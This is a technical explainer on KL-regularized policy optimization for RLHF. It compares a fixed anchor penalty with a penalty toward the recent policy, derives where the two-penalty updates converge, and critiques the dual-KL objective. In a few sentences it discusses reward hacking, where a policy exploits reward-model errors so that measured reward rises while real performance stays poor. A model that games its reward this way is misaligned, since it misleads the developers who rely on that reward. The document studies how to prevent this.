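# Fixed KL targets with moving proximal centers in policy optimization

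## The fixed reference, the recent policy and the two penalties

Policy optimization is a family of machine-learning methods that adjust a system so that its responses score better. A policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every text it could produce in response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use policy optimization to turn a model that merely continues text into an assistant whose answers people prefer. The score is usually a reward, a number produced by a separate reward model that developers train on human judgments about which of two answers is better.

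Training a policy only to raise the reward tends to go badly, so most methods also penalize it for moving away from a reference. The anchor, written π_0, is a reference policy that stays fixed throughout training, usually the original model or the version that developers first fine-tuned on example answers. The proximal center, written π_t, is the policy at a recent step t, so it changes during training. Several methods penalize distance from both, including magnetic mirror descent, Nash-MD, iterative Nash policy optimization, Nash Prox and a group of "dual-KL" objectives. The anchor is meant to determine where training ends, while the proximal center is meant to keep each step small.

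### The objective tied to the anchor

The usual measure of distance between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single prompt it is

KL(π‖π_0) = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_0(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. The logarithm inside the sum is the log-ratio of a response, and the KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the trained policy π. It equals zero when the two policies agree everywhere and is positive otherwise. It is also lopsided. If π abandons a response that π_0 often gave, the cost is modest, but if π often gives a response that π_0 almost never gave, the cost is high, and it is infinite if π_0 gave that response probability zero.

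The standard objective in RLHF is expected reward minus a multiple of this divergence:

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] − β KL(π‖π_0).

The weight β is the anchor coefficient. Among all probability distributions, exactly one maximizes J:

π*(y) = π_0(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_0(y) exp( r(y)/β ).

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, proves this with a Lagrange multiplier. There is a shorter route. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π_0(y) ) + β log Z, and put that into J. The terms in π_0 cancel, leaving

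J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The term β log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so J is largest only at π = π*.

The solution is thus the anchor reweighted by reward. For example, consider two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under the anchor, where the common answer has a reward of 0 and the rarer one has a reward of 1. The rarer answer's probability rises to about 0.23 with β = 1, about 0.45 with β = 0.5, and more than 0.999 with β = 0.1. As β grows very large, the solution approaches the anchor. A response with zero probability under the anchor stays at zero whatever its reward. For any bounded reward, the formula also limits how many times more likely a response can become than it was under the anchor (a density-ratio bound). Language models seldom give a response a probability of exactly zero, but, as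 Zhao notes, the probability of a whole text can be extremely small. In practice, a training algorithm tries to approximate π* instead of computing it by listing all responses.

The most common argument for an anchor is that the reward may be wrong. A reward model learns from comparisons among a limited set of responses, and it has to extrapolate when it scores anything unlike them. The comparisons also don't fix an absolute scale. Zhao shows that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted comparison unchanged. An optimizer that searches widely for high scores will find some that are high only because the reward model is wrong. This leads to reward hacking, where measured reward climbs while actual performance is poor. A policy that stays near the anchor mostly produces text similar to the reward model's training data.

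Another argument for the penalty would hold even if the reward model were accurate. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) motivates the penalty partly by cases where the solution must stay close to a known safe policy. If the original model almost never does some harmful thing, its developers may want that behavior to stay rare after training, and the anchor is the only term in the objective that contains any information about how rare it was.

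The first argument is weaker when a program can check the answer, as it can for much of mathematics. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) list work on such tasks that drops the anchor, and they regard the anchor as optional and task-dependent. The safety argument does not weaken in the same way, because a checker for mathematical answers has no bearing on how often the model does something harmful elsewhere.

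### Why a step should stay near the recent policy

Even if the reward were perfect, there would still be a reason to limit each training step. A step draws a batch of responses from π_t, scores them, and uses the scores to estimate which change in the model's parameters would raise the objective. This estimate describes the slope of the objective at π_t, and the slope may be quite different some distance away. The batch may also lack responses that a much-changed policy would favor. Correcting for this by weighting each old response by π(y)/π_t(y) gives very noisy estimates once some of those ratios grow large. He and colleagues describe how overlong steps cause drastic shifts in the policy and eventually collapse the model. Recovery is hard because the next batch comes from the damaged policy.

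Keeping each step short guards against this, but it does not limit how far the policy can move over a thousand steps, so it cannot replace a fixed reference.

Ordinary RLHF already has both restraints. Its classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the account of it in He and colleagues shows where each one sits. The anchor enters through the reward. For every token (a word or piece of a word) the algorithm subtracts β times the token's log-ratio from the reward, so that on average the policy pays the KL penalty in J. The recent policy enters through clipping. PPO works with an advantage A, which is the amount by which a response scored better than the average expected under π_t, and with the ratio u of a token's probability under the new policy to its probability under π_t. It then maximizes the average over tokens of

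min( u·A, clip(u, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ),

where "clip" cuts u off at the two limits. Take ε = 0.2. If the advantage is positive, raising the token's probability improves the objective until u reaches 1.2, after which a further rise brings nothing. If it is negative, the benefit of lowering the probability runs out at 0.8.

He and colleagues treat clipping as equivalent to a penalty of λ KL(π_t‖π), which is only loosely true. Clipping removes the incentive to push a sampled token's probability ratio past the limits, but it doesn't stop the policy from going past them or penalize its total distance from π_t. The penalty's KL divergence also takes its arguments in the opposite order from the anchor term's, so it averages over the old policy's responses rather than the new one's. Still, clipping and the penalty serve the same purpose, so it is fair to describe methods with two explicit penalties as a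 tidier version of standard practice. He and colleagues object that standard practice requires the policy to stay close to both references, and that the region where this is possible shrinks as π_t moves away from π_0.

### The two-penalty update

With both restraints written as KL penalties, one training step becomes

π_{t+1} = argmax_π { E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] − β KL(π‖π_0) − λ KL(π‖π_t) }.

The weight λ is the proximal coefficient. A large λ means short steps, so λ behaves like the inverse of a step size. The argument that produced π* also solves this problem:

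π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_0(y)^{β/(β+λ)} · π_t(y)^{λ/(β+λ)} · exp( r(y)/(β+λ) ).

The product of the first two factors, once normalized, is a geometric mixture of the anchor π_0 and the proximal center π_t, called the interpolated reference. Taking one two-penalty step is equivalent to solving the standard objective once with the interpolated reference in place of π_0 and β+λ in place of β. Each step changes π_t and therefore the mixture, so the one-step formula does not yet show where many steps lead.

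This design is easily confused with a moving anchor, in which the developer periodically replaces π_0 itself with a newer policy, leaving no penalty toward the original model.

The two-penalty update appears in several notations. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria…* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) calls the anchor the magnet and uses η for a step size. Munos and colleagues first form the geometric mixture, with weight ητ on the anchor and 1 − ητ on the recent policy, and then penalize the distance from it. The version by He and colleagues divides one overall strength between the two references in the proportions α and 1 − α.

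| Work | Anchor in its notation | Anchor coefficient β | Proximal coefficient λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, standard objective | π_ref | β | none |
| Sokota and colleagues, magnetic mirror descent | ρ | α | 1/η |
| Munos and colleagues, Nash-MD | μ | τ | 1/η − τ |
| He and colleagues, dual-KL objective | π_0 | α·β | (1 − α)·β |

The last two columns use each work's own symbols. The Nash-MD entries come from dividing its update by η, which leaves τ as the weight on the anchor and 1/η − τ as the weight on the recent policy. In the last row, lowering α while keeping the overall strength fixed both shortens the steps and weakens the anchor, so a difference in results between experiments could come from either change.

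### Fixed and moving centers in classical optimization

Optimization theory made this distinction long before anyone applied it to language models. For example, the function f(x) = ½(x − 1)² has its minimum at x = 1. Adding ½x², a penalty for distance from the fixed point 0, moves the minimum to x = ½. This is Tikhonov regularization, and the shift is intended as a compromise between minimizing f and staying close to the center. Suppose instead that the center moves at every step to the previous step's solution, so that each new point minimizes f(x) + ½(x − x_k)². Starting from 0, the sequence is ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, converging to 1. The penalty slows convergence but doesn't change the limit, because a squared distance has zero slope at its own center. Where the sequence stops moving, the penalty therefore has zero slope, and f must too.

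This second procedure is the proximal point method. It goes back to Martinet (1970), in *Brève communication. Régularisation d'inéquations variationnelles par approximations successives*. Martinet proved convergence for certain problems, with a constant penalty weight and every step solved exactly. Rockafellar (1976) developed the standard theory in *Monotone Operators and the Proximal Point Algorithm*. He let the weight vary, allowed approximate steps, and covered a much wider class of problems, including minimax problems, where one party minimizes what the other maximizes. If a solution exists and the penalty weight stays bounded, the iterates converge to a solution of the original problem (only in a weak sense in infinite-dimensional spaces). For problems with enough curvature, the distance to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, which is one half in the example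 above.

The steps can be approximate only if the sum of their errors over the whole run is finite. Rockafellar gives a counterexample in which the errors merely tend to zero and the iterates never settle, which can happen when the problem has more than one solution. No training step on a language model solves its subproblem exactly, and nobody checks that the errors have a finite sum.

Rockafellar's distances are squared Euclidean ones. Extending the approach to KL penalties requires mirror descent, a generalization of gradient descent. Beck and Teboulle (2003), in *Mirror descent and nonlinear projected subgradient methods for convex optimization*, credit it to Nemirovsky and Yudin; Nemirovski (2012), in *Tutorial on Mirror Descent*, dates the general scheme to 1979 and its modern proximal form to Beck and Teboulle's paper. Each step optimizes a linear approximation of the objective at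 the current point, together with a penalty for moving away from that point. The penalty is a Bregman divergence, B(x; y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ⟨∇ψ(y), x − y⟩, which is the gap at x between a convex function ψ and its tangent at y. If ψ is half the squared Euclidean length, the method is ordinary projected gradient descent. If ψ is negative entropy, which the Princeton course notes *ORF523* (2013) present as the setup for probability distributions, the penalty is the KL divergence and the step becomes π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( η q(y) ), where q(y) is the current score of response y. Magnetic mirror descent adds an anchor penalty to this step.

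### Preference games

So far each response has had its own reward. Several of the two-penalty methods instead start from a preference model P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′. They define P(π ≻ π′) as the average of this probability when y is drawn from π and y′ from π′. Training then becomes a game in which each player picks a policy, and a player's payoff is the probability that their policy's response is preferred.

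The case for the extra machinery is that preferences can be circular. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three equally common types of people. The first type always prefers y₂ to y₁, the second always y₁ to y₃, and the third always y₃ to y₂, and each type is otherwise indifferent. No type has circular preferences, but across the population y₂ beats y₁, y₁ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₂, each two times in three. No single response is best, and no assignment of one score per response can reproduce the pattern. There is still a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. In this example, both players choose each response a third of the time.

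The example also shows that maximizing a reward can be sensitive to small changes in such a population. If the first type becomes slightly rarer, a reward model ranks y₁ a little above the others, and maximizing its reward means giving y₁ every time. If the first type becomes slightly more common, the choice switches to y₂. The equilibrium probabilities shift only slightly in either case. This difference is largest without a KL penalty. With one, the reward-based solution π* also varies smoothly with the reward, so the policy shifts gradually between responses, at a rate that depends on β.

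Anchoring works in a game much as it does elsewhere. Both players pay β times their KL divergence from π_0, so that the first player's payoff against π′ is

P_β(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π‖π_0) + β KL(π′‖π_0).

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, the regularized equilibrium. Its form is already familiar. With the opponent's policy held fixed, the last term is a constant and the player faces the standard objective, with the win probability P(y ≻ π′) as the reward. At equilibrium both players use the same policy π_β, which therefore satisfies

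π_β(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp( P(y ≻ π_β)/β ).

The equilibrium policy appears on both sides of this equation, so the equation still has to be solved, unlike the explicit formula for π*.

Exploitability measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is the most any opponent can gain against the policy beyond an even contest. In a preference game, this is the maximum over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π), minus ½. In the circular example, a policy that always answers y₁ has exploitability ⅔ − ½ = ⅙, because an opponent that always answers y₂ wins with probability ⅔. The uniform policy has exploitability zero. The same definition with P_β in place of P measures the distance from the regularized equilibrium. Some researchers sum the gains available against both players, which doubles the figure in a symmetric game.

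In a game, unlike in ordinary maximization, a policy that trains against itself by mirror descent can cycle without ever settling. In the circular example, when the policy leans toward y₁, y₂ becomes the better reply; when it has moved to y₂, y₃ does; and then y₁ again. The policy's average over time has long been proven to approach the equilibrium, with an error that falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps. But using that average is awkward for a language model, because it would mean storing many past versions of the model and sampling from them. This is why researchers are interested in last-iterate convergence, in which the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

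In a game, the anchor's weight β can determine whether the current policy converges at all, as well as where. Sokota and colleagues point out that if β = 0 and the distances are Euclidean, their method reduces to simultaneous gradient steps by the two players, which are known to cycle or diverge at any positive step size.

Classical theory suggests that a penalty centered on the last iterate should not change the policy that training converges to. He and colleagues, however, consider it an advantage of their dual-KL objective that the interpolated reference drifts toward the optimal policy during training, which lets the policy reach high-reward responses that had low probability under the original model. This drift helps exploration, but the fixed reference kept the policy where the reward model was reliable and kept rare harms from becoming common. Does the penalty toward the recent policy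 change what the penalty toward the fixed reference guarantees?

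## Where the exact two-penalty update ends up

With a fixed reward and exact updates, the penalty toward the recent policy affects how many steps training takes but not where it ends. An exact update maximizes the objective over all probability distributions, with no sampling error and no limit on what the model can represent. Real training falls short of this, but the exact case separates the effect of the objective from the optimizer's errors. The single-step formula is standard. The multi-step formula and the numerical example are original derivations, short enough to check by hand.

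### From one step to many

For each response, the two penalties add up to

β log( π(y)/π_0(y) ) + λ log( π(y)/π_t(y) ) = (β+λ) log π(y) − β log π_0(y) − λ log π_t(y).

Subtracting this from the reward and averaging over π gives the whole objective as

−(β+λ) Σ_y π(y) log( π(y)/w(y) ), with w(y) = π_0(y)^{β/(β+λ)} · π_t(y)^{λ/(β+λ)} · exp( r(y)/(β+λ) ).

The numbers w(y) do not sum to one, but dividing them by their sum changes the objective only by a constant. The rest of the objective is −(β+λ) times a KL divergence, and this product reaches its maximum of zero when π equals the normalized w. The next policy π_{t+1} is therefore the normalized w, which is the one-step formula from the previous section.

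To see where repeated steps lead, write ℓ_t(y) for the log-ratio log( π_t(y)/π_0(y) ) and let ρ = λ/(β+λ). Taking logarithms of the update and subtracting log π_0(y) from both sides gives

ℓ_{t+1}(y) = ρ ℓ_t(y) + (1 − ρ) r(y)/β + constant.

The constant is the same for every response to a prompt and only makes the probabilities sum to one. Each new log-ratio is therefore a weighted average of the old one and r(y)/β, which is the log-ratio of the fixed-anchor optimum π*. If training starts at π_0, the first log-ratio is zero everywhere. One step brings it to (1 − ρ) r(y)/β, a second to (1 − ρ²) r(y)/β, and in general

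ℓ_t(y) = (1 − ρ^t) r(y)/β + constant.

When β is positive, ρ is below 1, so ρ^t shrinks to zero. The limit is r(y)/β, so the policy converges to π* for any λ.

When a run starts at the anchor, the policy after t steps is exactly the fixed-anchor optimum for a larger anchor coefficient, β/(1 − ρ^t). This coefficient equals β+λ after the first step and then falls toward β. The policy therefore moves steadily away from the anchor without overshooting the limit, and stopping early has the same effect as using a larger anchor coefficient. A run that starts elsewhere, such as at a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning, has an extra term, ρ^t ℓ_0(y). Until this term fades, the policy may be further from the anchor than the limit is.

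The proximal coefficient λ determines how fast the policy converges. The log-ratios get 99% of the way to their final values in 21 steps if λ is four times β, and in 463 steps if λ is a hundred times β. With λ = 0 they get all the way in one step, so the second penalty serves no purpose in the exact case.

Statisticians use the same recursion to sample from distributions that are hard to sample directly. Chopin, Crucinio and Korba (2023), in *A connection between Tempering and Entropic Mirror Descent*, study a sequence in which each distribution is a geometric mixture of the previous one and the target. The two-penalty update has this form, with π* as the target and β/(β+λ) as its weight. Chopin et al. prove that the KL divergence from the target falls at least geometrically and, in the notation used here, is at most a constant times ρ^t.

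Chopin and colleagues also allow the step size to vary. If λ changes during training, the product of the successive values of ρ replaces ρ^t. The limit stays the same as long as this product goes to zero, but if λ grows too quickly, it does not. With β = 0.2 and a λ that starts at 0.8 and doubles at every step, the policy converges to the optimum for an anchor coefficient of about 0.54 instead of 0.2. *Properties and limitations of geometric tempering for gradient flow dynamics* (2026) covers a target that moves along the path between start and destination, which corresponds to changing β during the run. Its recursion stays on the same path, so a schedule for either coefficient changes only the policy's position along that path.

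Sokota and colleagues obtain the same rate from a theorem about magnetic mirror descent that also covers games. The theorem limits the step size according to how quickly the scores change as the policies change. With a fixed reward, the scores don't change, so there is no limit and any positive λ works. Convergence in a preference game, where the scores change with the policies, needs a separate proof.

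### A three-response example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, and the anchor assigns them probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Let β = 0.2 and λ = 0.8, so ρ = 0.8. The table compares this run with one that has the same λ but no anchor penalty.

| Step | Policy with the anchor | Equivalent anchor coefficient | Policy without the anchor | Equivalent anchor coefficient |
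|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900, 0.090, 0.010 | none | 0.900, 0.090, 0.010 | none |
| 1 | 0.837, 0.138, 0.025 | 1.00 | 0.816, 0.152, 0.032 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.606, 0.265, 0.129 | 0.34 | 0.259, 0.315, 0.426 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.345, 0.322, 0.333 | 0.22 | 0.000, 0.017, 0.983 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.267, 0.316, 0.416 | 0.20 | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 | 0.04 |
| Limit | 0.259, 0.315, 0.426 | 0.20 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

With the anchor, the probability of the best response rises from 1% to about 43% and stays there. After ten steps, the policy is close to this limit, and KL(π*‖π_t) is about 0.024, well below the bound of 0.18 from the theorem of Sokota and colleagues.

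Without the anchor, β = 0 and ρ = 1, so nothing pulls the log-ratio back. Each step adds r(y)/λ, and after t steps the log-ratio is t·r(y)/λ plus a constant. The policy is then the fixed-anchor optimum for the coefficient λ/t, which falls as t grows. By step 10 the third response has 98% of the probability. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes keeping the reference at the initial policy as optimizing the KL-regularized target, and moving it to the latest policy at every iteration as optimizing the unregularized target.

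The two runs follow the same path, however. At step 4, the policy without the anchor is identical to the limit of the policy with it, because 0.8/4 = 0.2. A developer who knew exactly when to stop could get the same policy with no anchor penalty. The right step depends on λ and on the scale of the rewards. If the run without the anchor continues past that step, its policy keeps changing, whereas the anchored run converges to its limit.

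The anchor also limits the damage from inexact steps. Suppose each step misses its exact target by at most e in every log-ratio, apart from the constant. With the anchor, an error made k steps ago has been multiplied by ρ^k, so the total error never exceeds e(β+λ)/β (another original calculation). Without it, errors in the same direction add up for as long as training lasts. With the anchor, the errors therefore only need to be bounded, rather than have a finite sum as Rockafellar requires, though the final policy is then only near π*. The factor (β+λ)/β is 5 in the example but would be 101 if λ were a hundred times β, and then even a small, consistent bias in the updates could matter.

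### The dual-KL objective and its real anchor coefficient

He and colleagues write the two penalties with a total weight β and a share α between 0 and 1. Their dual-KL objective maximizes

E_{y∼π}[ A(y) ] − β [ α KL(π‖π_0) + (1 − α) KL(π‖π_t) ],

where A(y) is the advantage. Using it in place of the reward leaves the exact solution unchanged, because the average that it subtracts is the same for every response to a prompt.

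Their Proposition 4.1 rewrites this with a single penalty of weight β toward the interpolated reference, here proportional to π_0^α π_t^{1−α}. Theorem 4.2 then gives the solution of one step:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_0(y)^α · π_t(y)^{1−α} · exp( A(y)/β ).

Both results describe a single step, with π_t held fixed. To find where the steps lead, set π_{t+1} and π_t equal to the same policy π. Dividing both sides by π(y)^{1−α} leaves π(y)^α ∝ π_0(y)^α exp( A(y)/β ), and raising this to the power 1/α gives

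π(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp( r(y)/(αβ) ).

The final policy's anchor coefficient is therefore αβ, not the β in front of both penalties. This derivation is original, but it matches the general recursion with anchor coefficient αβ, proximal coefficient (1 − α)β, and ρ = 1 − α. The first step from π_0 gives the optimum for coefficient β. Later steps weaken the anchor, lowering the coefficient to αβ. If α = 0.1, the final log-ratios are ten times those after the first step.

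This matters when comparing methods, because two methods with the same β can have anchors of different strengths. The settings in He and colleagues show how large the difference can be. Dual-PPO is their version of PPO with both penalties in the reward, and Dual-PPO-Clip also keeps PPO's clipping.

| Method and setting | α | β | Anchor coefficient at the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 0.03 | 0.03 |
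| Dual-PPO | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Dual-PPO-Clip | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| DAR, language model as judge | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| DAR, trained reward model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

DAR, short for Dual-regularized Advantage Regression, is the practical algorithm that they build on Theorem 4.2. It turns each step into weighted supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate responses, and some responses count more than others. The algorithm draws responses from π_t and maximizes the average of

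( π_0(y)/π_t(y) )^α · exp( A(y)/β ) · log π(y).

The first factor reduces the weight of responses that have become much more likely than under the anchor. The second raises the weight of responses that scored above average. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that weighted fine-tuning fits the policy proportional to the sampling distribution times the weight, which makes the loss easy to check. Here π_t(y) times the weight is π_0(y)^α π_t(y)^{1−α} exp( A(y)/β ), as Theorem 4.2 requires.

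DAR leaves out each prompt's normalizing factor. This makes no difference for a single prompt, but one model has to serve all prompts, and Shu and colleagues point out that rescaling a prompt's weights changes how much that prompt contributes to the fit.

DAR divides the advantages by their standard deviation σ in each batch, so the anchor coefficient is αβσ in units of the original reward. If scores become more alike during training, σ falls and the anchor weakens, even with α and β fixed. Because of this normalization, the DAR and PPO rows in the table are on different scales.

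The other detail is that each weight is capped at 20. With β = 0.05, the advantage weight reaches 20 for a response 0.15 standard deviations above average, and would be about 485 million at one standard deviation. Early in training, when π_t is still close to π_0, most better-than-average responses therefore get the same weight, and the steps differ greatly from those in Theorem 4.2.

The cap does not move the fixed point, though. At the fixed point all responses to a prompt have equal weight, since otherwise the policy would change. The advantages average zero, so the average logarithm of the weights is −α KL(π‖π_0), which is never positive. The common weight is then at most 1, far below the cap. (The calculations about σ and the cap are original too, and assume enough samples to remove noise.)

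### Do separate penalties trap the policy?

He et al. argue that the region close to both references shrinks during standard RLHF, so high-reward policies outside it remain unreachable. The dual form is meant to avoid this by merging the two restraints into one flexible penalty.

In the exact case, merging the penalties has no such effect. Sokota and colleagues prove that a step of magnetic mirror descent is the same as an ordinary mirror-descent step on the anchored objective, with a different step size. An ordinary step of this kind first subtracts β times the current log-ratio from the reward, much as PPO does, and then applies only a penalty toward π_t. If that penalty has weight β+λ, the result is

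π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( ( r(y) − β ℓ_t(y) )/(β+λ) ).

Collecting the powers of π_t gives the two-penalty formula again. The separate and merged forms generate the same sequence of policies.

A hard step limit does not stop the policy short of the anchored optimum π* either, although the argument about overlapping regions may seem stronger in that case. He et al. model PPO as maximizing reward minus β KL(π‖π_0), subject to KL(π_t‖π) ≤ ε. An original proof uses the mixture (1 − s)π_t + sπ*, with s = 1 − e^{−ε}. The mixture gives every response at least 1 − s times its probability under π_t, so its divergence from π_t is at most log(1/(1 − s)) = ε, and the limit permits it. Because the anchored objective is concave, the mixture closes at least a fraction s of the gap between the objective's current value and its maximum. The best permitted policy does at least as well, so each step multiplies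 the remaining gap by at most e^{−ε}, however small ε is.

The policy would not get stuck even if it had to stay within hard regions around both π_0 and π_t. If the anchor also imposes a maximum KL divergence from π_0, the same proof works with the best policy inside that limit in place of π*. The region around π_t moves with the policy, so the overlap always leaves a path to that best policy, and only policies outside the anchor's limit stay permanently out of reach. PPO may still get stuck, because its clipping is cruder than a KL limit and real models cannot represent every distribution, but the overlap of the two regions would not be the cause.

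The dual form moves the policy further because its anchor is weaker. In the three-response example, the standard objective with β = 0.2 ends with 43% probability on the third response. The dual-KL objective with total weight 0.2 and α = 0.5 ends with 94%, and the standard objective with β = 0.1 ends with the same policy.

He and colleagues also describe the dual form as exploring beyond the support of the reference policy. This is literally impossible, because a response with zero probability under π_0 also has zero probability in the geometric mixture. Their proofs assume π_0 gives every response positive probability. The claim makes sense only for responses that were rare under π_0, and the standard objective can also make these common if β is small enough.

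The interpolated reference does drift toward better policies, but in the exact case this drift only lets many small steps add up to the full change in log-ratio, r(y)/(αβ).

### The limit on reward at a given distance

A comparison between methods should therefore hold the distance from the anchor, KL(π‖π_0), constant. The reward-versus-KL frontier is the curve giving the highest expected reward that any policy can reach at each value of this KL. The fixed-anchor optima trace this curve as β varies. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also makes this point about the whole family of such policies.

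The proof starts from the earlier identity for J, which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) and Shu and colleagues also derive: a policy μ falls short of the maximum by exactly β KL(μ‖π*). Suppose μ is just as far from π_0 as π* is. The two KL penalties in J are then equal and cancel, which leaves

E_{π*}[ r ] − E_μ[ r ] = β KL(μ‖π*).

The right-hand side is positive unless μ and π* are the same policy. If μ is closer to π_0 than π* is, μ's reward is lower still.

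In the three-response example, π* has an expected reward of 0.584 at a KL divergence of 1.67 from the anchor. Another policy at the same KL divergence moves probability onto the third response while keeping the first two in their original ratio of ten to one. It gives the third response, which is the best, a probability of 51%, compared with 43% under π*, but its expected reward is only 0.535. It raises the probability of only this rare response, although raising the second's would add less KL divergence. The shortfall of 0.049 is 0.2 times KL(μ‖π*), as the identity implies.

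Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove the same limit for a fixed KL budget. Exactly one policy within the budget has the highest reward, and it is the anchor reweighted by an exponential of the reward. They also prove that any policy that stays within the budget and almost matches the highest reward must be close to this best policy in KL divergence. A new objective therefore can't reach the frontier with a substantially different policy.

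Simple methods can come very close to the frontier. Best-of-n draws several responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyzes a variant that draws a random number of responses. The variant's KL divergence from the original model exceeds the optimal policy's by at most 0.007.

The dual-KL objective cannot exceed the same frontier. Its fixed point lies on the frontier and is the same policy that the standard objective reaches with coefficient αβ. If training starts at π_0, its intermediate policies also lie on the frontier. Any real advantage over the standard objective at equal distance must therefore come from better optimization that brings the practical algorithm closer to the frontier.

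Testing for such an advantage requires measuring every method's distance from π_0. In their reward-versus-KL comparison of DAR with other algorithms, He and colleagues instead report DAR's distance from the interpolated reference. Once the policy stops moving, its distance from π_t is zero, and the reported distance is at most α times its distance from π_0. The comparison uses α = 0.1, so DAR can look ten times closer to π_0 than it is.

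The search over PPO's anchor coefficient also went no lower than 0.01, which is above the effective values of 0.006 and 0.009 in the two Dual-PPO versions. A weaker anchor could therefore explain part of the higher rewards and win rates reported for those versions. This explanation is less convincing for DAR's lead over the RLOO and GRPO baselines, because their searches went down to 0.005 and 0.001.

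Yang and colleagues note that best-of-n often achieves a better trade-off in practice than sophisticated reinforcement-learning methods. Those methods therefore often fall short of the frontier, which leaves plenty of room for better optimization.

One cause is limited sampling. Shu and colleagues calculate that when training uses a fixed set of responses from the original model, even the best policy restricted to those responses loses β log(1/p) in J, where p is the share of π*'s probability that the set covers. In the three-response example, missing the third response loses 0.111, more than half of the 0.194 that training could have gained. Four samples from π_0, the number per prompt that He and colleagues use for DAR, miss it 96% of the time, compared with 20% for four samples from the anchored policy at step 10.

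Small steps with fresh samples therefore help a great deal, and this is the valid part of the argument for a moving center. But PPO also samples from the recent policy, so the benefit does not depend on the dual form.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide evidence that two methods can perform differently even when their exact solutions are the same. They studied reference resets, a form of moving anchor. With exact optimization, resetting at every iteration gives the same policy at iteration i as keeping the original reference and lowering the KL coefficient to β/i. In their experiments, resets did better than this schedule. They attribute this to flatter regions of the objective, where small parameter changes affect the objective less and the reward model is more accurate.

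The frontier concerns only the reward used in training. If that reward is imperfect, a policy below the frontier can still give better answers, and the win rate under a separate judge can rise without any improvement in the trade-off between training reward and KL.

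## Convergence proofs for preference games

With a fixed reward, the penalty for moving away from the recent policy affects only how long training takes. In a preference game, the opponent changes too and self-play can cycle, so convergence must be proved even when every update is exact.

The exact updates of the main methods all fit one formula:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_0(y)^{β/(β+λ)} · π_t(y)^{λ/(β+λ)} · exp( P(y ≻ o_t)/(β+λ) ).

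This is the two-penalty update, with the win rate against an opponent o_t in place of the reward. The methods differ mainly in their choice of o_t. It can be the current policy, a mixture of the current policy and the anchor, a provisional version of the next policy, or the next policy itself. (The common formula is original, but it only changes notation.)

Suppose the update no longer changes the current policy π_t, so π_{t+1} = π_t = π. Canceling the powers of π in the update leaves π(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp( P(y ≻ π)/β ), which is the equation for the regularized equilibrium π_β. The proximal coefficient λ drops out, as it did with a fixed reward, so the moving center doesn't change the target. The proofs still have to show that the policy reaches it.

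### Playing against the current policy

Magnetic mirror descent uses the current policy as the opponent. Sokota and colleagues analyze two players who update simultaneously. Because a preference game is symmetric, two players who start from the same policy make identical updates, so a single policy playing against itself is enough to represent both players.

The circular example from the first section, in which y₂ beats y₁, y₁ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₂ two times in three, shows what can go wrong. With a uniform anchor, the regularized equilibrium is the uniform policy for every β. An original calculation, accurate for policies close to uniform, shows that each step multiplies the KL divergence from the equilibrium by

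(λ² + 1/108) / (β + λ)².

Without the anchor, this factor is 1 + 1/(108λ²). It exceeds 1 for every λ, so the policy spirals away from the equilibrium however short its steps are. With β = 0.01, the factor drops below 1 once λ exceeds about 0.46. Both penalties are necessary at that setting because the anchor pulls the policy inward, and the proximal penalty keeps the steps short enough for this pull to outweigh the outward drift.

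Sokota and colleagues prove convergence for two-player zero-sum games in general. With η = 1/λ as the step size, their theorem gives

KL(π_β‖π_{t+1}) ≤ ( 1/(1+ηβ) )^t · KL(π_β‖π_1), provided that η ≤ β/L².

The factor 1/(1+ηβ) equals λ/(β+λ), the same ρ as in the fixed-reward case. Only the condition on η is new. The constant L measures how much the scores change when the policies change.

Under this condition, convergence is slow when the anchor is weak. At the largest permitted step and with L = 1, reducing the divergence a hundredfold takes about 460 steps when β = 0.1 and about 46,000 when β = 0.01. In a preference game, subtracting ½ from every preference probability changes none of the updates and leaves payoffs between −½ and ½. Sokota and colleagues show that L is at most the largest absolute payoff, so L can be set to ½, which lowers the two counts to about 120 and 11,500.

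In the circular example, even with the best constant λ, a hundredfold reduction takes about 430 steps when β = 0.01 and about 43,000 when β = 0.001, so the growth with 1/β² is not an artifact of the proof.

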